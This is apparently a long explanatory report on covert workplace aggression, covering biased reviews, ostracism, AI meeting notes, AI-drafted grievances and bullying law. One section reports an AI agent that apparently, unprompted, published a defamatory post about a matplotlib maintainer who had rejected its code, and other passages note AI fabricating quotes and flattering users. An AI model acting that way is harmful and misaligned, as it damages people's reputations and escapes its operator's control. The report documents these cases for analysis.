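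According to Balietti in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, some reviewers deliberately gave low scores to people competing for the same exhibition. Competition also made reviewers agree with each other less, and more good work was rejected, judging by 23,627 ratings from outsiders. However, the images became more varied and innovative. The reviews were anonymous, so the low scores came from self-interest rather than personal dislike.

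We can't tell from either experiment how often this happens in offices. Daniel might be more cautious than the participants, because he has to work with Ines next week and could lose his job, while they had little to fear from a rival they might never see again. But a promotion is worth far more than $25, and office rivals have years to build up grudges. The participants also gave scores, not written criticism, and the researchers could compare those scores with outside judges, which few workplaces have.

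When Carpenter and colleagues wrote, they knew of only two studies of sabotage outside the laboratory. A survey of Australian manufacturing firms found that workers put less effort into helping each other when promotion incentives were strong. The other study found more dirty play among football teams with more to gain from winning. Withholding help is at most a mild form of harm, but it is probably easier to imagine in an office than dirty play.

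### The faked recording in Maryland

In early 2024, a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Newsday reported that the voice expressed frustration with Black students and their test-taking abilities. Authorities accused the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, of using AI to fake Eiswert's voice after the two had discussed Darien's poor performance at work.

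One Instagram page that shared the clip has about 370,000 followers, according to The Banner. WMAR's *Disgraced ex Pikesville High athletic director sentenced for using AI* reports that the scandal led to threats of violence against Eiswert. Police arrested Darien more than three months after the recording appeared.

The original charges included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. In April 2025, under a plea deal, Darien entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanour, disturbing school operations. In that plea, he acknowledged that prosecutors could prove the case but did not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail. Law enforcement had also found evidence of child sex crimes, which led to a separate federal case.

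Eiswert, who was no longer the school's principal, told the court that he was "slowly rebuilding my professional career", according to *‘Life will never be the same’*, a news report on the site of FOP Lodge 4, a police union. The criminal case had established that the recording was fake, but more than a year later he was still dealing with the damage.

The Banner also found at least 29 false claims on four of Darien's job applications, including résumés he had sent to the school system. The school system had accepted those claims, and it then had to work out whether a recording of one of its principals was real.

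### An AI agent's attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept, and matplotlib requires each change to involve a human who understands the code. In February 2026, Shambaugh closed a proposal from "MJ Rathbun", an AI agent. An agent is an assistant that can take actions, in this case submitting code and publishing blog posts. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers.

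In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) reports that the agent then published a post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, and it mixed what it found with invented details and guesses about his state of mind. Shambaugh worried that an employer might one day ask a chatbot to review his job application and that the chatbot would find the post.

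About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked to its post without his account or the original discussion. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the dispute using quotations that AI had made up and attributed to him, and later withdrew the article.

An anonymous person who said they ran the agent came forward about a week after the attack. They called it a social experiment, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. In the statement Shambaugh published, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went online. They said they usually sent the agent only short messages, and told it to "act more professional" after hearing of the negative reaction. They left it running for six days after the attack.

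The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down" when it was right and not to be an "asshole". The file did not mention Shambaugh or include any instruction to retaliate.

Activity records collected by Shambaugh support the idea that the agent was working by itself. It published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that continued day and night. He estimated a 75% chance that it wrote the post without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Nobody has verified the operator's account, and someone who had ordered the attack would have good reason to tell the same story. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to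 an "alleged AI agent" and notes that humans had posed as agents elsewhere.

Shambaugh was unusually well placed to respond because he knew how such agents worked, recognised this one as software and had time to publish a detailed reply the next day or soon after. Matias (2026) was still asking on social media in November whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment.

### Why a slanted appraisal would go unnoticed

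Both attacks attracted attention because they were public and made claims that people could check. People could investigate whether Eiswert had said those words, and they could compare the agent's post with the discussion of its code. Perhaps two people will read Daniel's comment that Ines is still developing her judgement, and there is no recording or code to compare it with. His employer asked him for an opinion, so it even looks normal that the document exists.

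Ines may never find out that it harmed her. If she misses a promotion, the panel will probably tell her that another candidate was stronger, which could be true. In a close contest, a slightly lower mark from Daniel could have decided the outcome without anyone on the panel noticing.

Even a consistent bias is hard to detect from scores. Suppose honest reviewers' marks on a five-point scale vary around a fair mark with a standard deviation of one point, and Daniel's bias lowers each mark he gives Ines by half a point. With *n* independent reviews, the standard error of his average is 1/√*n*. The gap would take 16 reviews, or 16 years at one review a year, to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a difference as more than chance. This also assumes that someone knows the fair mark.

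An investigator can do better by looking at the work as well as the marks. If Daniel says that Ines's judgement is poor, he should be able to name decisions she got wrong, which others can check. Someone outside the department could assess a sample of her reports without seeing his comments, much as the postal worker assessed the envelopes. It also helps to know whether Daniel wanted the same promotion and whether he is harsher towards rivals than everyone else, because a low mark on its own could be honest.

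## Exclusion and withheld information

Daniel didn't invite Ines to the meeting and sent her the figures late, which left her nothing to quote. Someone can dispute a claim in a slanted review, but Ines can point only to a missing invitation and the timestamp on a late email.

Psychologists call this kind of behaviour ostracism. Brison and Caesens quote a definition by Sandra Robinson and colleagues, in which a person or group "omits to take actions that engage another organizational member" when doing so would be socially appropriate. The last condition matters because most omissions at work are harmless. Hershcovis (2017), in *Social Death at Work*, notes that most research groups ostracism with bullying and incivility, even though ostracism consists of failing to act rather than acting. Leaving a question unanswered can be ostracism. So can speaking in a language that one person present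 doesn't understand, which *Examining Workplace Ostracism Experiences in Academia* lists as a separate form.

### How researchers measure ostracism

Most studies of workplace ostracism use a ten-item questionnaire that Ferris, Brown and colleagues developed with six samples in *The Development and Validation of the Workplace Ostracism Scale* (2008). Its items describe slights such as having a greeting go unanswered, being shut out of a conversation and not being invited for coffee. Bianchi, Andersen and colleagues gave a newer four-item scale to 485 employees in *The Occupational Depression Inventory performs well in Norway* (2026). It includes the statement "Others treated me as if I wasn't there".

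Ferris and colleagues define workplace ostracism as the extent to which a person perceives that others ignore or exclude them. Like the lists of negative acts, their scale therefore can't establish intent. It also can't always establish that anyone left the person out, since an employee may feel ignored by colleagues who didn't see her.

The items are also mainly about company and conversation. If Daniel says good morning to Ines and invites her for coffee, she might score low on the scale and still miss every planning meeting. *Being ostracized versus out of the loop* (Jones, Ramsey and colleagues, 2021) examined whether missing out on information is a separate experience from ostracism. In the first study, a statistical model fitted employees' answers better when it treated the two as distinct. In the second, being out of the loop helped predict job satisfaction and other outcomes even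 after accounting for ostracism, and the two were about equally important. An employer that asks staff only whether colleagues ignore them will therefore miss part of the problem.

### Ostracism compared with harassment

In *Is Negative Attention Better Than No Attention?* (2015), O'Reilly, Robinson and colleagues used three studies to compare ostracism with harassment, by which they meant more active mistreatment such as insults, teasing and threats.

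The first was an online survey of American workers from many industries. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Workplace Ostracism More Distressing Than Harassment*, participants rated behaviours on how inappropriate and psychologically harmful each was, and how far their employer would punish it. They considered ignoring or excluding a colleague milder than belittling, teasing or gossiping about them, and less likely to be against the rules.

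In the second study, more than 70% of 1,300 full-time workers reported some form of exclusion in the past six months, and 48% reported harassment or bullying. Ostracism was more strongly associated than harassment with a weak sense of belonging, poor well-being and negative attitudes to work.

The third study used a staff survey from a Canadian university and checked three years later who had left. Employees who had reported ostracism were more likely to have left, while harassment did not significantly predict leaving. The researchers thought that ostracized employees left because they no longer felt they belonged, but the evidence for this explanation was weaker (*p* < 0.10, short of the usual threshold of 0.05).

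These results fit the effect/danger ratio well. Exclusion seems to do great harm, and O'Reilly and colleagues point out that someone accused of it can say they were too busy to reply or forgot to include the person. But the ratio concerns the harm an aggressor expects, and the first study suggests that people underestimate how much exclusion hurts. Some people who exclude a colleague may think they are being fairly mild.

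Distress could have affected what people reported in the second study, as in the bullying surveys. The effect may be stronger for ostracism, because an omission is more open to interpretation than an insult. This is less of a problem in the third study because whether someone left a job is a matter of fact, although unhappy people also leave more often.

Later research supports the link but does not establish its direction. Li, Xu and Kwan (2021), in *Consequences of Workplace Ostracism*, pooled 95 samples with 26,767 participants, all of which measured ostracism with the scale by Ferris and colleagues. The correlations below are corrected for measurement error.

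| Outcome | Samples | Participants | Correlation with ostracism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional exhaustion | 8 | 1,858 | 0.43 |
| Job satisfaction | 12 | 2,363 | −0.38 |
| Wanting to leave | 19 | 5,061 | 0.30 |
| Job performance | 17 | 4,261 | −0.27 |
| Harmful behaviour towards colleagues | 21 | 6,583 | 0.57 |

Li and colleagues used surveys that measured everything at the same time, which tends to produce higher correlations, so it wouldn't be fair to compare these figures with the lower correlations from longitudinal studies of bullying. *The role of unsustainable HR practices as illegitimate tasks* offers a closer comparison, citing research in which ostracism was more strongly linked to emotional exhaustion and cynicism than incivility or sexual harassment was.

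The last row of the table should interest investigators most. Ostracism may provoke people into spreading rumours or being rude, but colleagues also avoid people who behave badly. *The Dark(er) Side of Ostracizing Wrongdoers* (2025) describes ostracism as a common response to theft, dishonesty and bullying. If human resources finds that Ines has been curt with junior staff, her behaviour could be a result of her exclusion or a reason for it.

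Estimates of how common ostracism is vary as much as those for bullying. Brison and Caesens cite a meta-analysis that put it at 45% of employees, compared with 70% in O'Reilly's sample. Both figures must include many people who were left out by accident.

### Oversight, legitimate limits and intent

Hershcovis lists several reasons why people leave a colleague out. Some want to punish the person or change their behaviour, some want to avoid an awkward subject, and others are just busy or thoughtless. Targets seldom settle on that last explanation and tend to look for something they did wrong.

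A fourth possibility is that the organiser had a good reason. A meeting about redundancies has to be confidential, and a meeting of twenty people may be too large to reach a decision. Daniel could say that the planning meeting was for team leaders only, which would be a fair answer unless other analysts attended.

| What an investigator can check | Oversight | Legitimate limit | Deliberate exclusion |
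|---|---|---|---|
| Who else was missing | No clear pattern, or everyone missing from an old mailing list | Others in the same role | Ines alone among those whose work was on the agenda |
| What happened when she raised it | The organiser added her | The organiser gave a reason that fits other cases too | It happened again, or the reason changed |
| What she received afterwards | The notes, perhaps with an apology | Whatever concerned her work | Nothing, or the notes after she needed them |
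| The history of the invitation | Her name was never there | Her name was never there | Sometimes, someone removed it |

None of these signs is conclusive, and repetition is easy to misread. Suppose Daniel forgets any given person one time in ten, and each lapse is independent. The chance that he would accidentally leave Ines out of at least four of five meetings is then about 1 in 2,200. But if he copies his invitations from an email he wrote before she joined the team, a single mistake explains every omission. What he does after she points it out is therefore better evidence than the number of meetings she missed.

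Late information is easier to examine because there is usually a record of when the sender received it and when they passed it on. If Daniel received the figures on the afternoon before Ines's deadline, he sent them promptly, but if he had them for a week and had already given them to someone else, he has more to explain.

Employers find it hard to write rules against social exclusion. In the Telfer School of Management's *New Study Highlights Impact of Ostracism in the Workplace*, O'Reilly says that a manager can hardly order people to take a colleague to lunch, and that personnel rules seldom mention social exclusion. Exclusion from work is easier to regulate. An employer can require meeting organisers to invite everyone responsible for an agenda item, and can do so without accusing anybody.

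### Invitations and recipient lists

An assistant that only writes text can do little to help Daniel exclude someone or withhold information. It could draft his excuse, but he doesn't need help to leave someone out of an email. Agents that send messages and book meetings are more relevant, because they can carry out an exclusion for him or cause one by accident.

Scheduling agents generally work from a list of people that the user supplies. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes one that takes a short brief and a list of participants, checks their calendars and books a video call. It must report an error if the list is empty, but a list missing one name looks complete. A test in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) requires an agent to find a time that suits all the required attendees, whom someone else has chosen. If Daniel omits Ines, such an agent will probably book the meeting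 without her. This is an inference, because neither paper reports a test in which someone was deliberately left off the list.

A designer could give the agent access to earlier invitations and have it ask whether to add Ines, who usually attends. This would catch honest mistakes and make a deliberate omission harder to defend, because Daniel would have to say no and couldn't later claim he forgot.

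Researchers have measured accidental errors more directly. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) gave 24 models 690 office tasks involving email, calendars and customer records. In 2024, the best model had taken an unintended harmful action, such as emailing the wrong person, in 26% of tasks. By June 2026, the figure for the best model was 1.9%, though a small, cheap model still reached 44%. Many of the search tools returned no more than five results at a time, and models still sometimes treated these as the full list. An agent looking up a project's members could therefore leave out anyone beyond the first five.

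*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 206 email and calendar scenarios, and the best passed only 33.5%. That model passed two of the 12 scenarios that involved changing a calendar, although 99.7% of its individual operations ran without an error. The age of the models can't explain the gap between the two studies, since GPT-5.5 completed 95% of the WorkBench tasks and a version of it passed 28% of the EmailBench scenarios. The tests evidently differ a great deal, so neither shows how often an agent would forget someone in a real office. EmailBench does show why nobody might notice the omission, since calendar software will accept an invitation that leaves out Ines as valid.

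Some accidental exclusions would affect the same people each time. If an agent schedules meetings for the first hour when most of a team is free, it may keep choosing times when a part-time employee isn't working. Part-time staff already report more ostracism than full-time staff, according to a meta-analysis summarised in *Italian validation of the workplace ostracism scale (WOS)*.

Sending everything to everyone isn't a solution. Fortune (2026) quotes Arielle Patrick, a corporate strategy adviser, as saying that clients had lost legal privilege because an AI notetaker sent notes of a confidential meeting to a group that didn't include a lawyer.

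### AI meeting summaries

People who miss a meeting depend on the notes, as do managers who want to know whose idea something was. Many organisations now use an AI assistant to write the notes. If it leaves out what an employee said or credits it to someone else, people who rely on the notes may not know that she contributed.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately three models answered questions about 20 meeting transcripts. The best model gave faulty answers to 5.2% of the questions and the weakest to 15.3%. The researchers used a program that searched for difficult questions, so these are not everyday error rates. About 16% of the faults attributed something to the wrong speaker, and weaker models did this more often. The best model's characteristic fault was inventing tasks that nobody had agreed to. Its error rate was twice as high for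 informal product design meetings, which resemble ordinary office meetings, as for parliamentary sessions.

An assistant can also misidentify people. In an example from *OSynth* (2026), a system gave the same man a different made-up name in each of two meetings. It named him correctly once the researchers gave it a staff list and a sample of his voice. Without that information, Ines's work over several months could appear under several names.

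The best evidence on omission comes from politics. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. They used another model to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and compared each reconstruction with the original speech. Most of the models represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate less accurately than those who spoke early or late, and two small models often left them out altogether. GPT-5 showed little of this pattern.

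Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the bias. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the results reduced it considerably.

Cunningham and colleagues also showed why developers might overlook the problem. In an invented debate about office spending, John wants more doughnuts, Paul calls them a waste of money and Ringo would prefer pastries. A standard similarity measure scored a summary that left Ringo out at 0.71 and an accurate paraphrase that included all three at 0.62. When the researchers scored the summaries speaker by speaker, the paraphrase scored higher, at 0.56 to 0.51.

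AI summaries may also underrepresent unpopular opinions. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which collected 1,000 opinions on each question, every model's summaries represented participants less well if they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. A summary has to leave something out, and it can reasonably omit a view held by one person in a thousand, but in a meeting of six, a lone objection may be the most important point raised.

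*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), however, notes that a language model writing a summary can correct or compensate for some mistakes in the transcript, including speech attributed to the wrong person.

All of these studies concern accidents, so they offer only indirect evidence of how easily a user could get an assistant to play down one colleague's contribution. A user who controls the notes can also do this by hand. Either way, Ines is better off than she would be with a missing invitation if someone kept the transcript or recording, because an investigator can compare it with the notes and see what was left out.

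It also matters who checks the notes. *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated minutes in car engineering, discusses having the person who called the meeting revise them for accuracy. This works well in general, but not if Daniel called the meeting. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) instead has people correct wrongly attributed remarks during the meeting, so Ines could correct the record before anyone relied on it.

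Assistants can also draw people in. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) found that a language model facilitator got passive group members to take part and increased the range of information that groups shared, but didn't improve their decisions. Such a facilitator could help Ines if her colleagues talked over her in a meeting, but only if she had been invited.

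## AI-drafted complaints and the legal tests for bullying

At the end of May, Daniel told human resources that he was worried about Ines's tone with junior staff. Suppose that in June she submits a grievance, a formal complaint to her employer, about the planning meeting, the late figures and the peer review. If both use an assistant, human resources will have two calm, well-organised documents that give dates and cite the company's policy on respect at work. One comes from a target and the other from an aggressor, but human resources can't reliably tell which is which from the writing. An investigator has to find out what happened and whether it meets the legal test for bullying, which varies between countries.

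### What counts as bullying in law

Australia's Fair Work Act has a specific test for bullying at work. Bullying occurs when a person or group repeatedly behaves unreasonably towards a worker and this creates a risk to health and safety. The Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, can order the behaviour to stop but can't award money. The Act excludes "reasonable management action carried out in a reasonable manner", so a manager can criticise poor work if the criticism is fair and decently delivered.

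France's Labour Code prohibits "moral harassment", which means repeated acts that have the purpose or effect of degrading someone's working conditions in a way likely to harm their rights and dignity, health or career. Japan requires employers to prevent "power harassment", in which someone uses a stronger position to behave in a way that goes beyond what the work requires and harms the working environment. Under government guidelines, a colleague of the same rank can hold the stronger position if the target depends on that colleague's knowledge or cooperation.

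The UK has no statutory definition of bullying, so a target has to bring another kind of claim. The Equality Act 2010, which covers Great Britain, prohibits harassment related to characteristics such as sex, race, age or disability. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 covers harassment for any reason, but it generally requires conduct on at least two occasions, and courts apply it only to behaviour that is oppressive as well as unpleasant.

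| | Australia | France | Japan | Great Britain (Equality Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Required | Required, with no minimum period | Not strictly required, but frequency and duration matter | Not required |
| Standard | Whether the behaviour was unreasonable and created a risk to health and safety | Whether the acts were likely to harm dignity, health or career | How an average worker would experience it | The target's perception, the circumstances and whether the reaction was reasonable |
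| Intent to harm | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Management decisions | Excluded if reasonable and carried out reasonably | The employer can defend them with objective reasons | Excluded if within what the work requires | No specific exclusion |

None of these tests requires weekly acts for six months, as Leymann's threshold does, so Daniel's five acts in three months are not automatically too few. Ines also does not have to prove that he meant to hurt her, which removes some of the protection that acting covertly usually gives an aggressor. French law goes further by requiring the employer to show objective reasons for what happened once a worker presents facts that suggest harassment. If Daniel said he sent the figures late because he was busy, the employer would have to produce evidence of it.

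Ines could still lose in all four countries. A tribunal might accept that each act was reasonable, or that an unreasonable one was too minor to matter. In Japan she would have to argue that her need for Daniel's figures put him in the stronger position. In Britain she would also need to connect his behaviour to a characteristic such as her sex or age, and nothing he wrote mentions one.

An investigator has to establish who did what and whether it was unreasonable, however distressed the complainant is. In a case before the Fair Work Commission (2026), an employee found a pentagram and related items on her desk and didn't know who had put them there. Her employer described her as highly distressed. It checked the roster and security footage and identified two employees.

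### Complaints made in bad faith

An employer that wants to punish someone for a malicious complaint usually has to prove intent, although a target of bullying does not. French courts treat a harassment complaint as made in bad faith only if the person who made it knew that the alleged facts were false. Britain's Equality Act protects workers from retaliation for alleging discrimination or harassment unless the allegation is both false and made in bad faith.

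Setting the bar this high is justified because many honest complaints fail for lack of evidence, and targets would keep quiet if they could be fired for losing. But the same rules also make it fairly safe to use a complaint to harm someone. To support his complaint about Ines's tone, Daniel can pick two occasions when she really was short with a junior colleague and leave out the ten when she was patient. Every fact in his complaint would be true, and he could cause an investigation into Ines at little risk to himself, which is a favorable effect/danger ratio.

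The timing of a complaint can mislead people about its motive. HR Leader describes an employee of the engineering firm Stantec who was invited to a meeting after a sexual harassment complaint and accused his manager of bullying a week later. With help from an external lawyer, the company concluded that the manager had done nothing inappropriate, and the ruling on the employee's dismissal called his claims "unsupported allegations". Unsupported claims are not necessarily lies. Someone whose manager really is bullying them may also wait until a disciplinary meeting to complain, because silence has become riskier by then. If Ines complains in June, Daniel can say that she is retaliating for what he reported in May.

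### The anonymous email at the Financial Conduct Authority

A British case, *J Alom v The Financial Conduct Authority* (Employment Appeal Tribunal, 2025), shows how investigators can deal with two people who accuse each other. Mr Alom worked for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, where his friendship with a colleague had soured. In January 2020, he discovered that she had blocked his messages, and he approached her in the canteen, by his own account to "pick a fight". That evening she received an email from a sender using her own name. The sender threatened to report her for plagiarism and added, "I will certainly make sure I bring you down with me." Alom denied sending it.

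The colleague complained to human resources about the email and much else, including unwanted gifts, fake social media accounts and an anonymous phone call. Alom then made his own complaint, accusing her of spreading malicious rumours, making false complaints and making inappropriate comments about race. The regulator investigated his complaint separately and rejected all of it.

A search of Alom's work computer and emails found no evidence that he had sent the anonymous message. The investigator relied instead on what its author knew. The email mentioned the help he had given his colleague with a 300-word application, her place on a master's course and that security had escorted her to her car. When human resources asked whether he had sent it, he first replied that he had "no thoughts or comments", and he denied it outright only when asked again. The investigator concluded that he was probably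 the author and that the email amounted to harassment. She did not uphold the other harassment allegations. For example, she found that the gifts were unwanted but were not harassment, and that no evidence linked him to the phone call.

The regulator dismissed Alom in April 2021, after a disciplinary hearing led by a different manager. It also found that he had breached confidentiality by emailing two managers a recommendation from the report on his own complaint. An employment tribunal later rejected his claims of unfair dismissal, race discrimination and victimisation.

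The tribunal itself found, on the balance of probabilities, that Alom had written the email. It reasoned that only he and his colleague knew all the details in it, and that she was unlikely to have forged a message accusing herself of cheating. The email's language also resembled that of his other correspondence, and he had offered no credible alternative.

Alom's appeal was about procedure, so the Employment Appeal Tribunal did not decide afresh who wrote the email. In September 2025 it dismissed every ground:

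- The regulator had not given Alom transcripts of his colleague's interviews, but the charges concerned only two emails. He had copies of both, along with the investigator's report.
- Human resources had written a script for the manager at the disciplinary hearing that called one of Alom's answers "evasive". The judge saw force in the argument that this wording was inappropriate, but the tribunal was entitled to believe that the manager had made up his own mind.
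- Even if the computer search had breached Alom's right to privacy, the regulator had not relied on its results to dismiss him.
- The tribunal took about nine months to issue its written decision. That was too long, but the panel had reached its decision the day after the hearing, and the mistakes in the written reasons did not show that he had been denied a fair one.

These events took place before ChatGPT was available. If the author had used an AI assistant, some of the evidence would have been weaker. An assistant can remove an author's habits of spelling and phrasing, and two people who use the same one may start to sound alike. It can't include details from a private conversation or a 300-word application unless someone supplies them, so what the author knew would still be useful evidence. Alom's hesitant denial was the weakest part of the case, since an innocent person might also answer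 human resources curtly, but better evidence already supported the same conclusion.

### The dispute at Fujifilm

The best-documented case of an employee using AI to pursue a bullying complaint involves Marcus Wibmer, a senior software developer who had worked at a Fujifilm subsidiary in Australia for more than a decade. According to the technology magazine Information Age, a colleague told him in May 2025 that his work had "caused more pain than gain". Wibmer replied "far q", which he later said was a typing error for "far out". The exchange lasted about 45 minutes. He said the criticism had offended him and asked for an apology, but did not accept the one his colleague offered at a meeting.

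He then sent managers a series of long emails drafted by AI. He used them to revive an allegation that another colleague had tried to hit him in 2019, raise the company's dress code and say the company had denied him natural justice (a fair procedure). The company had already investigated his original complaint and held two meetings about it. He eventually also alleged sex discrimination, sexual harassment and breaches of workplace law. He consulted ChatGPT on his phone during some meetings.

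Fujifilm dismissed Wibmer in August, describing him as "ungovernable". He challenged the dismissal at the Fair Work Commission, where Deputy President Tony Slevin ruled that it was not harsh, unjust or unreasonable. Slevin found the emails "needlessly detailed", combative and out of proportion to the dispute. Wibmer called AI a "collaborator" but said he had reviewed and edited the drafts and accepted responsibility for them. In Slevin's view, AI had given him "a false sense of security" about whether his messages were acceptable at work.

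FairWork Mate's *the Applicant v Fujifilm Data Management Solutions Pty Ltd* (2026) reports that Wibmer sought permission to appeal, challenging findings of dishonesty, among other things. The Commission's appeal bench refused because he had not shown an arguable error and the case depended on its own facts.

This dispute escalated in the open. Wibmer sent the emails in his own name, and the ruling that they gave him false confidence suggests that he believed in them. It is harder to say how much AI contributed to the escalation. He had already turned down the apology when the emails began, and people wrote rambling complaints long before they had AI assistants. An assistant could still have made things worse by supplying legal arguments whenever he asked, or by agreeing with him, as assistants often do. The chat logs would show whether he requested the extra allegations or the assistant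 proposed them.

The volume of complaints may have mattered more to the colleague and managers than whether they were sincere or malicious. An assistant reduces the time it takes to make an allegation far more than the time it takes to investigate one. Someone could use that to wear down a colleague, since each extra allegation would give the colleague something new to answer. Investigators can limit the damage by separating a broad complaint into specific allegations and deciding which need an answer, much as the Financial Conduct Authority reduced a long list of accusations to two emails.

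### How often people use AI to complain

Most of the figures come from employers, their lawyers or tribunals. A survey that asks managers whether they have ever seen an AI-drafted grievance can make the practice look more common than it is. If 5% of grievances involved AI and every manager handled twenty, about 64% of managers would see at least one.

Australia has more detailed figures, though they cover tribunal cases, many of them about dismissal, rather than internal company complaints. The Fair Work Commission hired a consultancy, Pivot, to survey 408 applicants and 211 respondents (mostly employers) and interview 18 people. According to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases*, about 40% of the applicants said they had used generative AI to prepare or manage their case. Of those, 77% had used ChatGPT, and around 60% relied on a free version. The true share may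 be higher, because applicants were more willing to admit using AI if they thought nobody would hold it against them.

The Commission's members, who decide the cases, reported signs of AI use by at least one side in 50% to 75% of the cases they handled in the six months to March 2026. That range could be accurate even if most applicants and most employers didn't use AI. For example, if 40% of applicants and 30% of employers used it independently of each other, 58% of cases would involve AI on at least one side.

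The number of cases is also rising quickly. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that claims passed the previous year's record of 44,000 before the financial year ended. In March, the Fair Work Commission's *FWC Bulletin* (2026) projected that dismissal claims alleging breaches of workplace rights would rise by 80% over three years. The Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, attributes the overall growth mainly to AI rather than to changes in the labour market.

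He may well be right, since AI tools spread during the same period, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused the increase. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) notes that the increase also coincided with many more people representing themselves. That could be another effect of AI, if people who would once have hired a lawyer or given up now ask ChatGPT, or it could have other causes.

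A rise in the number of cases doesn't necessarily mean the cases are weaker. Michelle Dawson, who runs the law firm Emplawyer, told Dynamic Business that many claims clearly prepared with AI "smack of opportunism" or lack merit. But lawyers can recognise careless use of AI more easily than careful use, so the claims they notice are probably worse than average. Pivot found that some applicants checked what the AI wrote and asked it to argue against their own case, while others accepted confident answers without question. The second group was more likely to bring weak claims, expect unrealistic settlements and cite cases that didn't exist.

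None of these surveys measured malice. If honest and malicious complainants are equally likely to use an AI assistant, an investigator can't infer a complainant's motives from their use of one. Even an accurate detector of AI-written text would not help human resources choose between Ines's complaint and Daniel's.

### Workers without lawyers

The strongest argument for letting people use AI to complain is that many have nobody else to ask. Gregory Baker taught computing at Macquarie University in Sydney as a casual employee, and the university declined his request to make the job ongoing. He represented himself at the Fair Work Commission with the help of AI agents and won in 2026. Monash Lens' *An ‘AI legal team’ has won its first case* calls this "a rare win for access to justice".

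Baker's dispute was over casual employment, not bullying, and he was not a typical applicant. Silvapulle, Dieckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Hasta la vista, confidentiality*, note that the outcome depended on the evidence, not on the AI-produced material. But Baker told Information Age that the case "would never have happened" without AI. He also thought other people were using ChatGPT "really badly and wasting everyone's time", and said he didn't know the solution.

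The benefit could be greater for targets of bullying, some of whom are exhausted or ill by the time they complain. According to Wolters Kluwer (2026), AI encourages applications partly by lowering the "administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers" that used to make people give up. For Ines, an assistant could put five scattered incidents in order and explain which policy applies. Treating the tidy result as suspicious would be unfair, since a lawyer or union representative might have produced something similar.

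She would need to be careful about what she gave the AI. Silvapulle and colleagues examine how a worker's use of AI can breach obligations to an employer. Pasting coworkers' emails or a confidential report into a public assistant might do so, which would give Daniel a genuine complaint about her.

Weak claims harm other applicants as well as employers. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports Hatcher as saying that it had become harder to identify weak cases and dispose of them quickly, which affects how soon the Commission can deal with good ones. The delay is hardest on people who still work beside the colleague they have accused.

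### Responsibility for a drafted text

Tribunals have so far consistently treated the person who submits AI-written text as responsible for it. Irish guidance from May 2026 treats such submissions as the party's own work, according to the law firm Matheson. Australia's rules are more detailed. Under the Fair Work Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026), people who have used generative AI to prepare a document since 20 October 2026 must say when and how they used it and check that the document is correct and relevant. Witnesses must also confirm that a statement reflects their own knowledge and words.

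These rules apply to employers too. HRD reports that the Commission may disregard a document that breaks the rules or give it less weight, and could order costs or dismiss the case. Knowingly giving the Commission false information was already a crime, punishable by up to 12 months in prison.

Relying on AI backfired for two Australian workers before the rules took effect. The April issue of the Fair Work Commission's *FWC Bulletin* (2026) summarises the case of Hoverd, a machine operator who resigned over a change to his shifts and argued that his employer had forced him out. He relied on nonexistent terms that AI had supposedly extracted from his contract, and admitted they did not exist only after being reminded that he was giving sworn evidence. The Commission dismissed his application, finding that he had deliberately misrepresented facts. Hall & Wilcox's *Self-represented litigant makes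 an AI-generated claim* (2026) describes the other case, in which a former Aldi employee had to pay $1,230 towards the company's legal costs after using AI to bring a claim with no reasonable prospect of success.

An AI-drafted document can also be partly right. Legal Futures' *"AI has its limits", tribunal tells ex-Axiom Ince employee* reports that a former employee of the law firm used AI to calculate his losses for a British tribunal claim. The judge told him that AI "has its limitations", accepted only the figures that his spoken evidence supported, and awarded him £16,262. Axiom Ince, which had collapsed, did not defend the claim.

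The Australian rule about a witness's own words is particularly relevant to bullying, where much of the evidence is one person's account of another's behaviour. Suppose Ines tells an assistant that Daniel sent her the figures at five o'clock on the evening before her deadline. The assistant might write that he deliberately withheld critical information. Ines knows when he sent the figures, and the timestamp proves it, but the assistant's version states a guess about his motives as fact. If Daniel shows that he received the figures only that afternoon, she will look dishonest, and human resources may also doubt what she says about the meeting.

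An employer can't ignore Ines's complaint just because it was drafted with AI, since none of the legal tests depends on who wrote it. It can interview her without the document in front of her, ask her to describe each incident, and then look for an email, invitation or witness to confirm it. Daniel should face the same questions. If he is worried about her tone, he should be able to say whom she spoke to, when and roughly what she said, and the junior staff can say whether they remember it that way. A vague answer wouldn't prove that he acted in bad faith, but it would leave human resources with no specific allegation for Ines to answer.

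## How an assistant changes effort, responsibility and judgement

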